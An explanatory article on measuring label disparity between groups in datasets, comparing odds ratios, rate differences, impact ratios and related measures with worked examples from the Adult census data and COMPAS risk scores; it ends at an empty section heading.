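# Measuring how far labels differ between groups in a dataset: odds ratios and their alternatives

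## Groups, labels and the table that relates them

Label disparity is how unevenly an outcome is distributed across groups of people in a dataset. The outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label, is recorded for each person, such as hired or not hired, income above or below a threshold, or a low, medium or high risk score. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that an auditor uses to sort people when checking data for bias. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, trace one common measure of disparity, the ratio of two groups' success rates, to a 1971 rule of California's Fair Employment Practice Commission. People now also use this ratio to check a dataset before training a decision system on it, because a model that learns from past outcomes can also learn the disparity.

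Measures of the disparity include odds ratios, differences and ratios of rates, a newer measure called Uniform Bias, and coefficients such as Cramér's V that summarize a whole table of groups and labels in one value. The choice of measure can change how large a gap appears and which of two datasets appears to have the larger one. However, all of these measures are calculated from the same table of counts and measure distance from the same condition.

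A label is statistically independent of group membership when every group has it at the same rate as the dataset as a whole, so that learning a person's group does not improve a guess about the label. In symbols, with S for the group and Y for the label, P(Y = y | S = s) = P(Y = y) for every group s and label y. *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues, 2024) defines an unbiased dataset as one that meets this condition, which other writers call statistical parity or demographic parity. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) lists independence alongside two other fairness criteria, separation and sufficiency. Those two relate a model's predictions to the true outcomes, so only independence, of the three, applies to a dataset with one recorded label and no predictions.

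### Two groups and two labels

The simplest case has two groups and two labels. The usual example is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), which has 48,842 rows from US census data of 1994. Each row describes one person, and the label is whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the rows to the Current Population Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau, and found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used them. The dataset's makers split the rows at random into 32,561 for training models and 16,281 for testing them, according to the documentation in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. The counts below, which Scarone and colleagues use, match the training part.

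| | Over $50,000 | $50,000 or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,179 | 9,592 | 10,771 |
| Men | 6,662 | 15,128 | 21,790 |
| Total | 7,841 | 24,720 | 32,561 |

Statisticians call this a contingency table. The totals along its edges are the margins, with group sizes in the right-hand column and label frequencies in the bottom row. Dividing a cell by its row total gives the rate of that label in the group. If the higher income counts as the favourable label, the favourable rate is 1,179/10,771 (10.9%) for women, 6,662/21,790 (30.6%) for men and 7,841/32,561 (24.1%) overall.

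Odds are calculated from the same cells as rates. The odds of a label are the number of people in a group who have it divided by the number who lack it, whereas the rate divides by everyone in the group. Women's odds of a high income are 1,179 to 9,592, or about 0.12, and men's are 6,662 to 15,128, or about 0.44. When a label is rare, the odds are close to the rate, as they are here for women (odds of 0.12 and a rate of 0.11). The difference grows as the label becomes more common, and at a rate of 50% the odds are 1.

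The margins also determine the counts expected if income were independent of sex. Women would then hold a proportional share of the high incomes, 10,771 × 7,841 / 32,561, or about 2,594. The actual count is 1,179, about 1,415 fewer. With the margins fixed, one fewer high-earning woman means one more high-earning man, one more low-earning woman and one fewer low-earning man, so all four cells differ from their expected counts by the same 1,415. A two-by-two table with given margins therefore has only one quantity free to vary, and the common measures scale it in different ways.

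| Measure | Calculation for Adult | Value | Value with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio (men to women) | 0.440 / 0.123 | 3.58 | 1 |
| Impact ratio (women to men) | 10.9% / 30.6% | 0.36 | 1 |
| Mean difference (men minus women) | 30.6% − 10.9% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Uniform Bias (women) | 1 − 10.9% / 24.1% | 0.55 | 0 |

These four measures always agree on whether a gap exists. If a is the women's rate and b is the men's, both strictly between 0 and 1, then the ratio a/b is 1 and the difference b − a is 0 only when a = b. The odds a/(1 − a) rise whenever the rate rises, so the odds ratio is 1 only when the rates are equal. Uniform Bias compares a with the overall rate, which is an average of a and b weighted by group size. The overall rate exceeds a by 0.67 × (b − a), where 0.67 is the men's share of the rows, so the two are equal only when a = b. It also follows that all four measures always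 show the same group behind.

The measures give different sizes for the gap. Some of the difference is convention, because either group's rate can go on top in a ratio. With men on top, the impact ratio is 2.79, meaning that men reach the higher bracket at 2.79 times the rate of women. But the odds ratio from the same four cells is still 3.58. A difference of 0.20 also sounds modest next to a shortfall of 55%, and the counts don't determine which of these figures is the true size of the gap.

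All four values also depend on the income threshold. Ding and colleagues point out that in 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual income overall but the 89th among women. They rebuilt the dataset with the actual incomes, varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, and trained a model at each setting. The gap between groups in the models' favourable predictions changed substantially with the threshold. In the recorded labels, the difference in rates must shrink towards zero when the threshold is very low or very high, because nearly everyone then falls on the same side. A figure such as 0.20 therefore reflects both sex and the $50,000 threshold.

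Researchers differ on whether to treat such a table as a sample. Besse and colleagues put confidence intervals around the impact ratio, because the estimate can be unstable when one group is much smaller than the other. In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) leave out sampling corrections because, they argue, developers mostly train a model on one particular dataset, so that dataset's properties matter more than its relation to the population it came from. The choice would matter a good deal for a group of forty people, but it makes little practical difference for Adult. If Adult's rows were a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on the difference in rates would be under one percentage point.

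### More groups and more labels

The second dataset has three labels and comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the tool labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Low is the favourable label. Scarone and colleagues keep all three labels and cross them with sex and with race, which they reduce to white and non-white.

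| | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 19,489 | 7,143 | 4,510 | 31,142 |
| White men | 12,202 | 2,862 | 1,273 | 16,337 |
| Non-white women | 5,637 | 1,589 | 665 | 7,891 |
| White women | 4,159 | 894 | 375 | 5,428 |
| All men | 31,691 | 10,005 | 5,783 | 47,479 |
| All women | 9,796 | 2,483 | 1,040 | 13,319 |
| All non-white | 25,126 | 8,732 | 5,175 | 39,033 |
| All white | 16,361 | 3,756 | 1,648 | 21,765 |
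| Everyone | 41,487 | 12,488 | 6,823 | 60,798 |

Each record in this table is a score. ProPublica received data on 18,610 people, and each pretrial defendant among them had at least three scores: for recidivism, for violence and for failure to appear in court. The copy of the raw file in Baselight's *COMPAS Recidivism Racial Bias* has 60,843 rows and a column for each score's scale. The table's 60,798 records therefore almost certainly combine the three kinds of score and include the same defendant several times. This isn't a problem for comparing measures on a common set of counts. But percentages from the table are shares of scores, not of people, and a margin of error computed from 60,798 would be too narrow.

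The label here is a tool's forecast, whereas the income label in Adult is, survey error aside, a fact about the person. Whether defendants were arrested again is a separate variable, which ProPublica had to add by matching court and jail records. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, reports an error rate close to 4% in that matching. Those errors affect comparisons of scores with later arrests, but not the table of scores by sex and race.

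The label is independent of the group when every cell in the table matches its expected count. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues write n_g for the number of people in group g, n_y for the number with label y and n for the total, so a cell's expected count is n_g × n_y / n. For high scores among non-white men, the expected count is 31,142 × 6,823 / 60,798, or about 3,495, while the actual count is 4,510.

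A table with G groups and K labels has (G − 1)(K − 1) quantities free to vary once its margins are fixed. The four groups and three labels here give six, so there is no longer a single gap to scale. Non-white men receive a high score 14.5% of the time and white women 6.9%, a ratio of 2.1. For low scores, the rates for the same two groups are 62.6% and 76.6%, a ratio of 0.82. White men and non-white women are close on high scores (7.8% and 8.4%) and further apart on low ones (74.7% and 71.4%). Four groups make six pairs, so with three labels there are eighteen such comparisons to report.

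There are two common ways to describe the table with fewer numbers. One is to use what Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call a global measure, which gives one value for the whole table, instead of a local measure, which gives a value for one combination of group and label. The other is to merge labels until only two remain, though Grazioso and colleagues warn that this can hide disparities among the merged labels.

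### Gaps, discrimination and representation

A departure from independence does not by itself prove discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues make this point about European Union law, under which a statistical disparity may establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The respondent must then prove that there was none. The court still has to decide whether the disadvantage is of the kind the law forbids and whether something justifies it. Discrimination can also be present when the rates are equal.

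The COMPAS data show how much the judgement depends on information outside the table. Non-white defendants are 1.75 times as likely as white defendants to have high scores (13.3% against 7.6%), and men are 1.56 times as likely as women (12.2% against 7.8%). The ratios are fairly close, but Scarone and colleagues report a consensus that the racial difference constitutes discrimination, while they leave it to experts to decide whether the difference between the sexes is discrimination or a real social pattern that should not be corrected. The counts alone cannot justify treating the two differently. ProPublica plotted the scores of black and white defendants, noted that the distributions alone take no account of other factors, such as criminal history, and then ran a regression that did.

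The counts also can't be used to determine how a gap arose, because different causes can produce exactly the same table. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses the term annotation bias only for cases in which annotators or algorithms label equivalent content differently depending on the group it mentions. A hiring record could have a similar fault if managers rated equally good candidates differently. It could also be accurate if the candidates' qualifications differed, perhaps because of unfairness at an earlier stage.

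Under-representation is a different fault. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues separate representational bias, an imbalance in the sizes of the groups, from stereotypical bias, an association between group and label. Representational bias does not depend on the label. Women make up only 33% of the rows in Adult, and duplicating every woman's row would almost even out the sexes, at 21,542 women to 21,790 men. The favourable rates would stay at 10.9% for women and 30.6% for men. (The overall label rate would fall from 24.1% to 20.8%, which matters for measures that use it.) Groups can also differ in size when there is no association with the label. In an example from Scarone and colleagues, 150 women and 450 men apply to a company, which hires 50 of the women and 150 of the men. Women are a quarter of the applicants, but the company hires a third of each sex, so the label is independent of sex.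 The two faults are easy to confuse. The paper introduces its Adult example with a warning about insufficient representation of groups, but then describes a gap in label rates.

Judging representation also requires a standard, and the literature uses more than one. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* compares group shares with those of a reference population. Several of the measures that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues collect, some of them from ecology, treat equal group sizes as the ideal. Men account for 78% of the COMPAS records, which is a marked imbalance if groups should be equal in size. That share may still match the reference population, because ProPublica received the scores of everyone the county assessed in those two years.

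## The case for the odds ratio

The share of women and the share of favourable labels in a dataset often depend on how the data was collected. The main argument for the odds ratio is that it stays the same when only the collection method changes those shares. The impact ratio and the mean difference change with the share of favourable labels, and Uniform Bias changes with both shares.

### Calculation and proof

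The odds ratio is the odds of a label in one group divided by its odds in another. In Adult, it is men's odds of a high income, 6,662/15,128, divided by women's, 1,179/9,592. Dividing by a fraction is the same as multiplying by its inverse, so the calculation reduces to one division:

(6,662 × 9,592) / (1,179 × 15,128) = 63,901,904 / 17,835,912 = 3.58

The numerator is the number of high-earning men times the number of low-earning women, and the denominator is the number of high-earning women times the number of low-earning men. Each product contains exactly one cell from every row and one from every column, which is why the invariance holds.

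For the proof, let a and b stand for the numbers of women with and without a high income, and c and d for the numbers of men with and without one. The odds ratio is then bc/(ad). Multiply the women's row by r, the men's row by s, the high-income column by t and the low-income column by u, where all four constants are positive. The cells become rta, rub, stc and sud, and the odds ratio becomes

(rub × stc) / (rta × sud) = bc/(ad).

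Each constant occurs once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so all four cancel. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) gives the same algebra for probabilities and traces discussion of the property back to the statistician George Udny Yule in 1912. According to lecture slides on data mining from the University of Helsinki (2010), most measures for rating association rules lack this property.

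If an auditor counts the other label as favourable, the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. Swapping the two columns turns bc/(ad) into ad/(bc), so men's odds of a low income are 1/3.58, or 0.28, times women's. The impact ratio doesn't simply invert. Men are 2.79 times as likely as women to have a high income, but women are only 1.28 times as likely as men to have a low one (89.1% against 69.4%). An auditor could therefore make the disparity look larger or smaller by choosing the label. This isn't possible with the odds ratio or with the mean difference, which only changes sign.

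### Sampling by group and by label

Multiplying a row by a constant has a practical counterpart, which is collecting one group more thoroughly than the other. Multiplying a column corresponds to collecting one label more thoroughly. The table below applies both to Adult, first by keeping half the men and then, starting again from the full data, by keeping a quarter of the low earners. (A random draw would give counts close to these.)

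| | All rows | Half the men | A quarter of low earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high and low income | 1,179 and 9,592 | 1,179 and 9,592 | 1,179 and 2,398 |
| Men, high and low income | 6,662 and 15,128 | 3,331 and 7,564 | 6,662 and 3,782 |
| Odds ratio | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Impact ratio | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Uniform Bias | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Sampling by label is routine in medicine. A random sample would contain hardly anyone with a rare disease, so in a case-control study epidemiologists recruit patients and healthy people separately and compare how many in each set had some exposure, such as smoking. According to CTSpedia's *Odds Ratio*, a reference page for clinical researchers, the epidemiologist Jerome Cornfield pointed out in the 1950s that the odds ratio for exposure equals the odds ratio for disease, which drew attention to the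 usefulness of the design. The same equality holds in Adult. The odds that a high earner is a man are 6,662/1,179 = 5.65, the odds that a low earner is a man are 15,128/9,592 = 1.58, and their ratio is again 3.58.

Suppose a lender keeps records of every loan that defaulted but only one in twenty that were repaid. An auditor who doesn't know that fraction can't recover the true default rates of two groups, and so can't calculate their difference, but can still calculate their odds ratio. If defaults are rare, the odds ratio will also be close to the ratio of the true default rates, because the odds of a rare label are close to its rate.

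Selection by group, by label, or by both independently leaves the odds ratio unchanged, but selection that depends on the combination of group and label can change it. If Adult were missing half of its high-earning women and nobody else, the odds ratio would double to 7.17. Selection can also make the estimate less precise without changing its value. If Adult's rows were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 3.35 to 3.83. With only a quarter of the low earners, it would widen slightly, to between 3.31 and 3.88.

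### Edwards's theorem

Any other measure with the same invariance is a function of the odds ratio. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) credits the statistician A. W. F. Edwards with arguing in 1963 that measures of association must be functions of the odds ratio. Scholz and Hasenclever (2009) prove a version of this claim for use in genetics in *A Canonical Measure of Allelic Association*.

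Their version assumes that all four cells in the table are above zero. It also assumes that the measure depends only on the proportions in the table, so a dataset ten times as large with the same proportions has the same value. Finally, it assumes that multiplying a row or column by a positive constant doesn't change the value.

The proof works by rescaling every table until both groups are the same size and both labels are equally common. For Adult, this means multiplying the women's row by 2.985 and the high-income column by 4.298:

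| | High income | Low income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 15,128 | 28,635 | 43,763 |
| Men | 28,635 | 15,128 | 43,763 |

The odds ratio of this balanced table is the square of 28,635/15,128. Once the margins are fixed, only that ratio can vary, so the odds ratio determines all the proportions in a balanced table. Any two tables with the same odds ratio therefore rescale to the same balanced proportions. A measure that rescaling doesn't change must have the same value for both tables as for the balanced one, so it can depend only on the odds ratio.

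This result requires invariance to rescaling both the rows and the columns. If a measure only had to stay the same when the rows were rescaled, any function of the two groups' rates would qualify, including the impact ratio and the mean difference. If it only had to stay the same when the columns were rescaled, any function of men's share of high earners and their share of low earners would qualify. Only the odds ratio and its transformations meet both requirements.

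Scholz and Hasenclever argue on genetic grounds that a measure should have the invariance, a claim the theorem does not establish. The frequencies of gene variants drift and differ between populations, whereas the association between two sites on the genome should reflect how often recombination separates them. They add that the invariance matters most when comparing tables with markedly different margins. An auditor comparing a firm that hires 5% of applicants with one that hires 50% has such tables, although it is debatable whether hiring rates are as incidental as variant frequencies.

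*Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables* (2013) uses a looser definition, under which a measure of association has to rise with the odds ratio only among tables with the same margins. The covariance, which is the share of people in a cell minus the share expected under independence, meets that condition without being a function of the odds ratio. Someone can therefore reject the stronger assumption without making a mathematical mistake, because the decision depends on what they want to measure.

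### Yule's coefficients and logistic regression

Edwards's theorem leaves the scale open. The odds ratio runs from zero to infinity with 1 as the point of no association, so 3.58 and its inverse, 0.28, look unequally far from 1 even though they describe the same gap. Yule proposed two coefficients that run from −1 to 1 instead, with zero for independence. If λ is the odds ratio, they are

Q = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1) and Y = (√λ − 1)/(√λ + 1).

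For Adult, Q is 2.58/4.58 = 0.56 and Y is 0.89/2.89 = 0.31. Both rise whenever the odds ratio rises, so all three rank datasets in the same order. But Q and Y differ for the same table, so comparing one dataset's Q with another's Y is misleading.

Q and Y are both differences between two shares. For Q, we pair every man in Adult with every woman and keep the pairs in which exactly one of the two has a high income. The man is the high earner in 78.2% of these pairs and the woman in 21.8%, and Q is the difference. Y is the mean difference in the balanced table above, where 65.4% of men and 34.6% of women have a high income. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* notes that the ordinary correlation coefficient also equals Y in that table.

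To settle the scale, Scholz and Hasenclever also require the measure to spread arbitrary tables evenly between −1 and 1. The result depends on what counts as an arbitrary table. If all sets of four proportions are equally likely, their formula gives 0.40 for Adult, so about 70% of such tables have a smaller odds ratio.

The odds ratio is also the quantity that logistic regression estimates. This standard model for yes-or-no outcomes treats the logarithm of the odds as a sum of contributions from each predictor. With sex as the only predictor, the fitted model for Adult is

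log odds of a high income = −2.10 + 1.28 × (1 for a man, 0 for a woman).

The constant, −2.10, is the logarithm of women's odds, 0.123. The coefficient for sex, 1.28, is the logarithm of the odds ratio, 3.58. If a researcher keeps all the high earners and a quarter of the low earners, the odds quadruple for both sexes, so the constant rises by the logarithm of 4 (1.39) and the coefficient stays at 1.28. A model fitted to data sampled by label therefore estimates the coefficient for sex correctly but not the constant.

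*A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) describes how researchers use logistic regression to study discrimination in decisions such as granting a benefit. The coefficient for the sensitive attribute is the change in the log odds of a favourable decision with the other predictors held constant, so it is the logarithm of a conditional odds ratio. The odds ratio therefore has the practical advantage of putting the raw and adjusted gaps on the same scale.

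### The odds ratio in discrimination research

Most of the measures in this field came from other fields, and Romei and Ruggieri trace their names mainly to biostatistics and epidemiology. They report that legal researchers have widely considered the odds ratio, but legislators and courts had mostly settled on other measures. By their account, UK legislation mentions the difference in rates, the EU Court of Justice has focused on the ratio of the rates at which groups are denied a benefit, and US laws and courts mainly refer to the ratio of the rates at which groups receive one. But the odds ratio has had some official standing in the United States. Scarone and colleagues cite an analysis of rules issued in November 2020 by the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which oversees the employment practices of government contractors. The rules made the impact ratio the usual measure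 but allowed the agency to use others, including the odds ratio.

Computer scientists at the University of Pisa pioneered the use of data mining to discover discrimination, and the odds ratio was among the measures they used. Their method searches past decisions for rules such as "if the applicant is a woman and a veterinarian, then deny credit". In this rule, veterinarians are the context, and the method compares women with everyone else in it. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) scores each rule by its extended lift, the group's rate of denial divided by the rate for everybody in the context. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) introduced several measures calculated from each rule's contingency table.

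One measure in the collection is the odds lift, which *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) defines in full. In the example, it is the odds of denial for women who are veterinarians divided by the odds for the other veterinarians. It is undefined if the method finds no denials among the others or only denials among the women. The odds lift is an odds ratio calculated within a context. With all of Adult as the context and a low income as the unfavourable decision, women's odds are 8.14, men's are 2.27 and the odds lift is 3.58. This matches the earlier figure because putting women's odds in the numerator and switching to the other label each invert the ratio, so the two changes cancel.

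The choice of measure matters in this method because an analyst has time to examine only the highest-ranked contexts. In *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) compared the measures' rankings on the German credit dataset, which classes 1,000 bank customers as good or bad creditors. The groups of interest were women who were not single, foreign workers and older people. For each measure, the researchers listed the 1,000 rules with the largest gaps. The measures always agreed on which group was behind, but their lists differed. Among the measures that compare a group with everyone outside it, the EU and US ratios produced the lists with the least overlap, even though they apply the same calculation to opposite labels.

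The odds ratio is the ratio of denial rates (the EU measure) divided by the ratio of approval rates (the US measure), and its list was a reasonable compromise between the EU and US lists. The EU list's cutoff was a ratio of denial rates of at least 2.10. The US list left out a rule with a ratio of 7.77, while the odds ratio's list left out none above 2.48. On the US measure, where lower values are worse and the cutoff was 0.75, the EU list left out a rule at 0.43, while the odds ratio's list left out none below 0.52. The mean difference did better than the odds ratio on the US measure, leaving out none below 0.63, but it left out a rule with a ratio of denial rates of 6.26. This evidence comes from one small dataset, and the odds ratio's list also included a rule with a ratio of denial rates of only 1.52. Still, the evidence supports using the odds ratio to screen for gaps when nobody has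 decided whether approvals or denials matter more.

### How many people a gap affects

Because of the same invariance, the odds ratio can't measure how many people a gap affects. The table below holds the odds ratio at Adult's 3.58 and varies how common the label is among women. The last column assumes 10,000 people of each sex.

| Women's rate | Men's rate | Additional men with the label |
|---|---|---|
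| 0.1% | 0.36% | 26 |
| 10.9% | 30.6% | 1,963 |
| 50% | 78.2% | 2,818 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 72 |

For a given odds ratio, the difference in rates is largest when the two rates are equally far above and below 50%, where it equals Yule's Y. An odds ratio of 3.58 is therefore compatible with any difference from just above zero to 31 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the odds ratio can rule out a larger difference, but can't tell whether the gap affects 26 people or thousands.

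Adult contains about 235 million pairs of one man and one woman, and in 65% of them both people have the same label. Q leaves out these pairs and the information in them, so it stays the same when a label becomes rare and nearly all pairs have matching labels. The mean difference divides the same surplus of pairs in which the man earns more by all 235 million pairs, instead of by the remaining 35%, which gives 0.20.

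No formula can avoid this loss, because, as *Measuring Dependence between Events* points out, a measure with this invariance cannot also be proportional to the covariance. Adult has 1,415 fewer high-earning women than it would if sex and income were independent, and this shortfall is the covariance multiplied by the number of rows. If half the men are removed, the expected number of high-earning women falls and the shortfall drops to 1,063, while the odds ratio remains 3.58.

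## The case for differences and ratios of rates

An odds ratio alone doesn't determine how many people a gap affects, because that number depends on the groups' rates. The mean difference and the impact ratio compare those rates directly. An auditor can explain either measure to anyone who understands percentages, and courts and regulators already use both. But the two measures can rank gaps by size differently, and researchers disagree about which to prefer.

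### Equal points and equal proportions

The mean difference is one group's favourable rate minus another's. It has this name because a group's favourable rate equals its average label when the favourable label is coded as 1 and the other as 0. It also works for numerical labels such as salaries, whereas the odds ratio needs a yes-or-no label. In Adult the mean difference between men and women is 0.196, so another 2,114 of the 10,771 women would be in the higher bracket if women had the same rate as men.

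The impact ratio is one group's favourable rate divided by another's, usually with the disadvantaged group's rate as the numerator. The mean difference is the difference between the two rates in percentage points. The hypothetical employers below show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Women hired | Men hired | Mean difference | Impact ratio for hiring | Impact ratio for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
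| 1% | 11% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 89% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 11.00 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

A ten-point gap can mean that men are eleven times as likely to get the job, if the hiring rates are 1% for women and 11% for men, or that women are eleven times as likely to be turned away, if the rates are 89% and 99%. An impact ratio of 0.50 can also describe very different gaps. Raising women's rate to men's would give a job to one more woman in every hundred who apply if the rates are 1% and 2%, but to forty more if they are 40% and 80%.

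An impact ratio depends on which label it is calculated for, so anyone reporting one has to name the label. In the last two columns, Adult's ratio is 0.36 for a high income and 1.28 for a low one. Switching labels only changes the sign of the mean difference, because a group's two rates always add up to 100%.

### The argument for ratios

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how far one measure constrains the other. They subtract the smaller rate divided by the larger from 1, so that equality is 0 for both measures. The result is a ratio gap, which simplifies to

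ratio gap = (larger rate − smaller rate) / larger rate.

The ratio gap is therefore the difference divided by the larger rate. For Adult, it is 0.196/0.306 = 0.64, which is 1 minus the impact ratio of 0.36. No rate exceeds 1, so the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. If a rule caps the ratio gap at 0.2, the difference can't exceed 20 points. But a small difference can still come with a large ratio gap. In the paper's example, a tool wrongly flags 2% of black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference is one point, but the error is twice as common for black defendants.

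The same paper proves a tighter relation for rates within a known range. If both rates lie between a and b and differ by d, the ratio gap is between d/b and d/(a + d). For example, if two groups' hiring rates are ten points apart and both are between 40% and 70%, the impact ratio must be between 0.80 and 0.86. With the same difference but rates between 1% and 41%, it can be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.76. Knowing the difference therefore leaves the ratio much more uncertain when the label may be rare in one of the groups.

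Yeh and colleagues then drew the parameters of simple prediction models at random, 1.5 million times for each setting. They used the COMPAS data and a collection of political statements marked as lies or not. The models' accuracy was between 30% and 70%, and within that range the difference in accuracy between groups nearly determined the ratio. False positive and false negative rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so for these the difference determined the ratio much less closely. When the researchers removed the sensitive attribute and its close proxies from the inputs, the differences in these error rates became small, but the ratio gaps still ranged from 0 to 1. A small difference could therefore arise without any attempt to make the model fair.

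They advise using the ratio unless there is a reason not to for the particular application, and reporting both measures when using the difference. They also found that researchers may choose between the two out of habit. Five of the teams they spoke to had used one of these measures to train models for papers at a leading fairness conference, and all five had chosen the difference because earlier papers had used it.

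In an appendix to *No-Free-Fairness*, a paper on the limits of fair learning, Than (2026) makes a more general case for ratios. Than defends measuring disparity as one group's average cost divided by another's, where a cost can be any undesirable outcome. Than argues that a one-point gap is negligible between risks of 50% and 51% but is a doubling between 1% and 2%. The relative gap can also widen while both groups' rates improve. If two groups' rejection rates fall from 20% and 10% to 8% and 2%, the difference shrinks from ten points to six, but the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. Than adds that epidemiologists already use the ratio, which they call relative risk, and that regulators often set limits as ratios.

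These arguments are strongest for rare harms, and they depend on choosing the right label. If an employer rejects 2% of women and 1% of men, the ratio of rejection rates is 2, but the ratio of hiring rates is 98/99, or about 0.99. A regulator who checked only the hiring ratio would miss the doubling. The bound in Yeh and colleagues' paper has the same limitation. Capping the ratio gap for the favourable label caps the difference in rates, but not the ratio gap for the unfavourable label.

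Ratios are also unstable when both rates are close to zero. Going from one rejection to three among 10,000 people triples the rate, though two people could account for the change. Than sets a floor, c, and divides by c whenever the rate in the denominator is lower. With a floor of 1%, rates of 0.03% and 0.01% give a value of 0.03 instead of 3. The auditor still has to decide where rates become too small to matter, and when the denominator is below that point, the measure depends on the absolute size of the numerator.

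### Žliobaitė's test on synthetic data

An earlier comparison, *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015), argued against ratios. It tested how well each measure recovered known amounts of discrimination in artificial datasets. Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership. To inject 50% discrimination, Žliobaitė selected half of the people at random and reassigned their groups so that the regular group had the highest scores in that half and the protected group had the lowest. Everyone above a cutoff score then received the favourable label. Žliobaitė varied the size of the protected group, the overall rate of favourable labels and the amount of discrimination injected, and averaged 100 runs for each setting.

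The mean difference rose in proportion to the injected amount, but its scale depended on the size of the protected group and the overall label rate. If the protected group makes up 90% of the people and 90% of everyone gets the favourable label, full discrimination gives the label to all of the regular group and 89% of the protected group. The mean difference is then only 0.11, even though every rejection falls on the protected group. When the label was rare, ratios made a small amount of discrimination look large. If the protected group is still 90% but the overall label rate is 10%, injecting 10% discrimination produces rates of about 9% and 19% and an impact ratio of 0.47. Žliobaitė considered this an exaggeration, although someone persuaded by Than would point out that the protected group does have about half the chance of getting the label.

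Žliobaitė recommended the normalised difference, which recovered the injected amount in every setting. It is the mean difference divided by the largest mean difference possible with the same margins. In Adult, the largest difference would occur if all 7,841 high earners were men, which would give men a rate of 36.0% and women a rate of zero. The normalised difference is therefore 0.196/0.360, or 0.55. This equals Uniform Bias for women, as it always does when the better-off group has at least as many members as there are favourable labels. Žliobaitė considered the plain mean difference adequate if groups and labels are close to balanced, and advised against ratios because they are hard to interpret.

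The normalised difference recovers the injected share of discrimination because of how the procedure injects it. The gap is the largest the margins allow among the people whose groups the procedure reassigns, and zero on average among everyone else. The mean difference for the whole dataset is therefore the injected share times the largest possible gap, and the normalised difference divides it by that gap.

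A different kind of injected discrimination would favour a different measure. Suppose a company would hire men and women at the same rate, but a manager rejects half of the women it would have hired. The impact ratio is 0.50 regardless of the hiring rate or the number of women who apply, while the normalised difference changes with women's share of the applicants. If the manager instead took offers away from ten in every hundred female applicants, the mean difference would always be 0.10. Žliobaitė's experiment is good evidence that margins affect the common measures, but it can't establish which measure is correct without an argument that real discrimination works like the reassignment.

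### Comparisons among several groups

With more than two groups, an auditor also has to decide which groups to compare. Žliobaitė lists three options for k groups. Comparing every pair takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, comparing each group with everyone outside it takes k, and comparing each group with one regular group takes k − 1. An auditor can also compare each group with the one that has the highest favourable rate. The table applies three of these four methods to low risk scores in the COMPAS data.

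| Group | Rate of low scores | Ratio to white men | Ratio to white women (highest rate) | Ratio to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 62.6% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| White men | 74.7% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Non-white women | 71.4% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| White women | 76.6% | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

A fixed reference group such as white men makes reports easy to compare over time, but the auditor has to justify the choice. Using the group with the highest rate avoids that decision, and comparing it with the group with the lowest rate gives the largest pairwise gap. Here that gap is 0.82 as an impact ratio and 14.0 points as a mean difference. But a very small group can have the highest rate by chance and become the standard for all the others. Comparing each group with everyone else can hide a disadvantage. Non-white women have a lower rate than both white men and white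 women, yet their ratio is 1.05 because more than half of the remaining records belong to non-white men.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) instead compares each group with the whole population, using either a difference or a ratio. Measured by this difference, non-white men are 5.7 points behind, not 14.0. The gap is smaller partly because they make up 51% of the records and so lower the overall rate they are compared with.

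If a single figure is needed, Žliobaitė, drawing on conversations with legal experts, favours the largest of all the comparisons. The alternative is an average weighted by group size, which can almost hide a severe gap for a small group.

### The four-fifths rule

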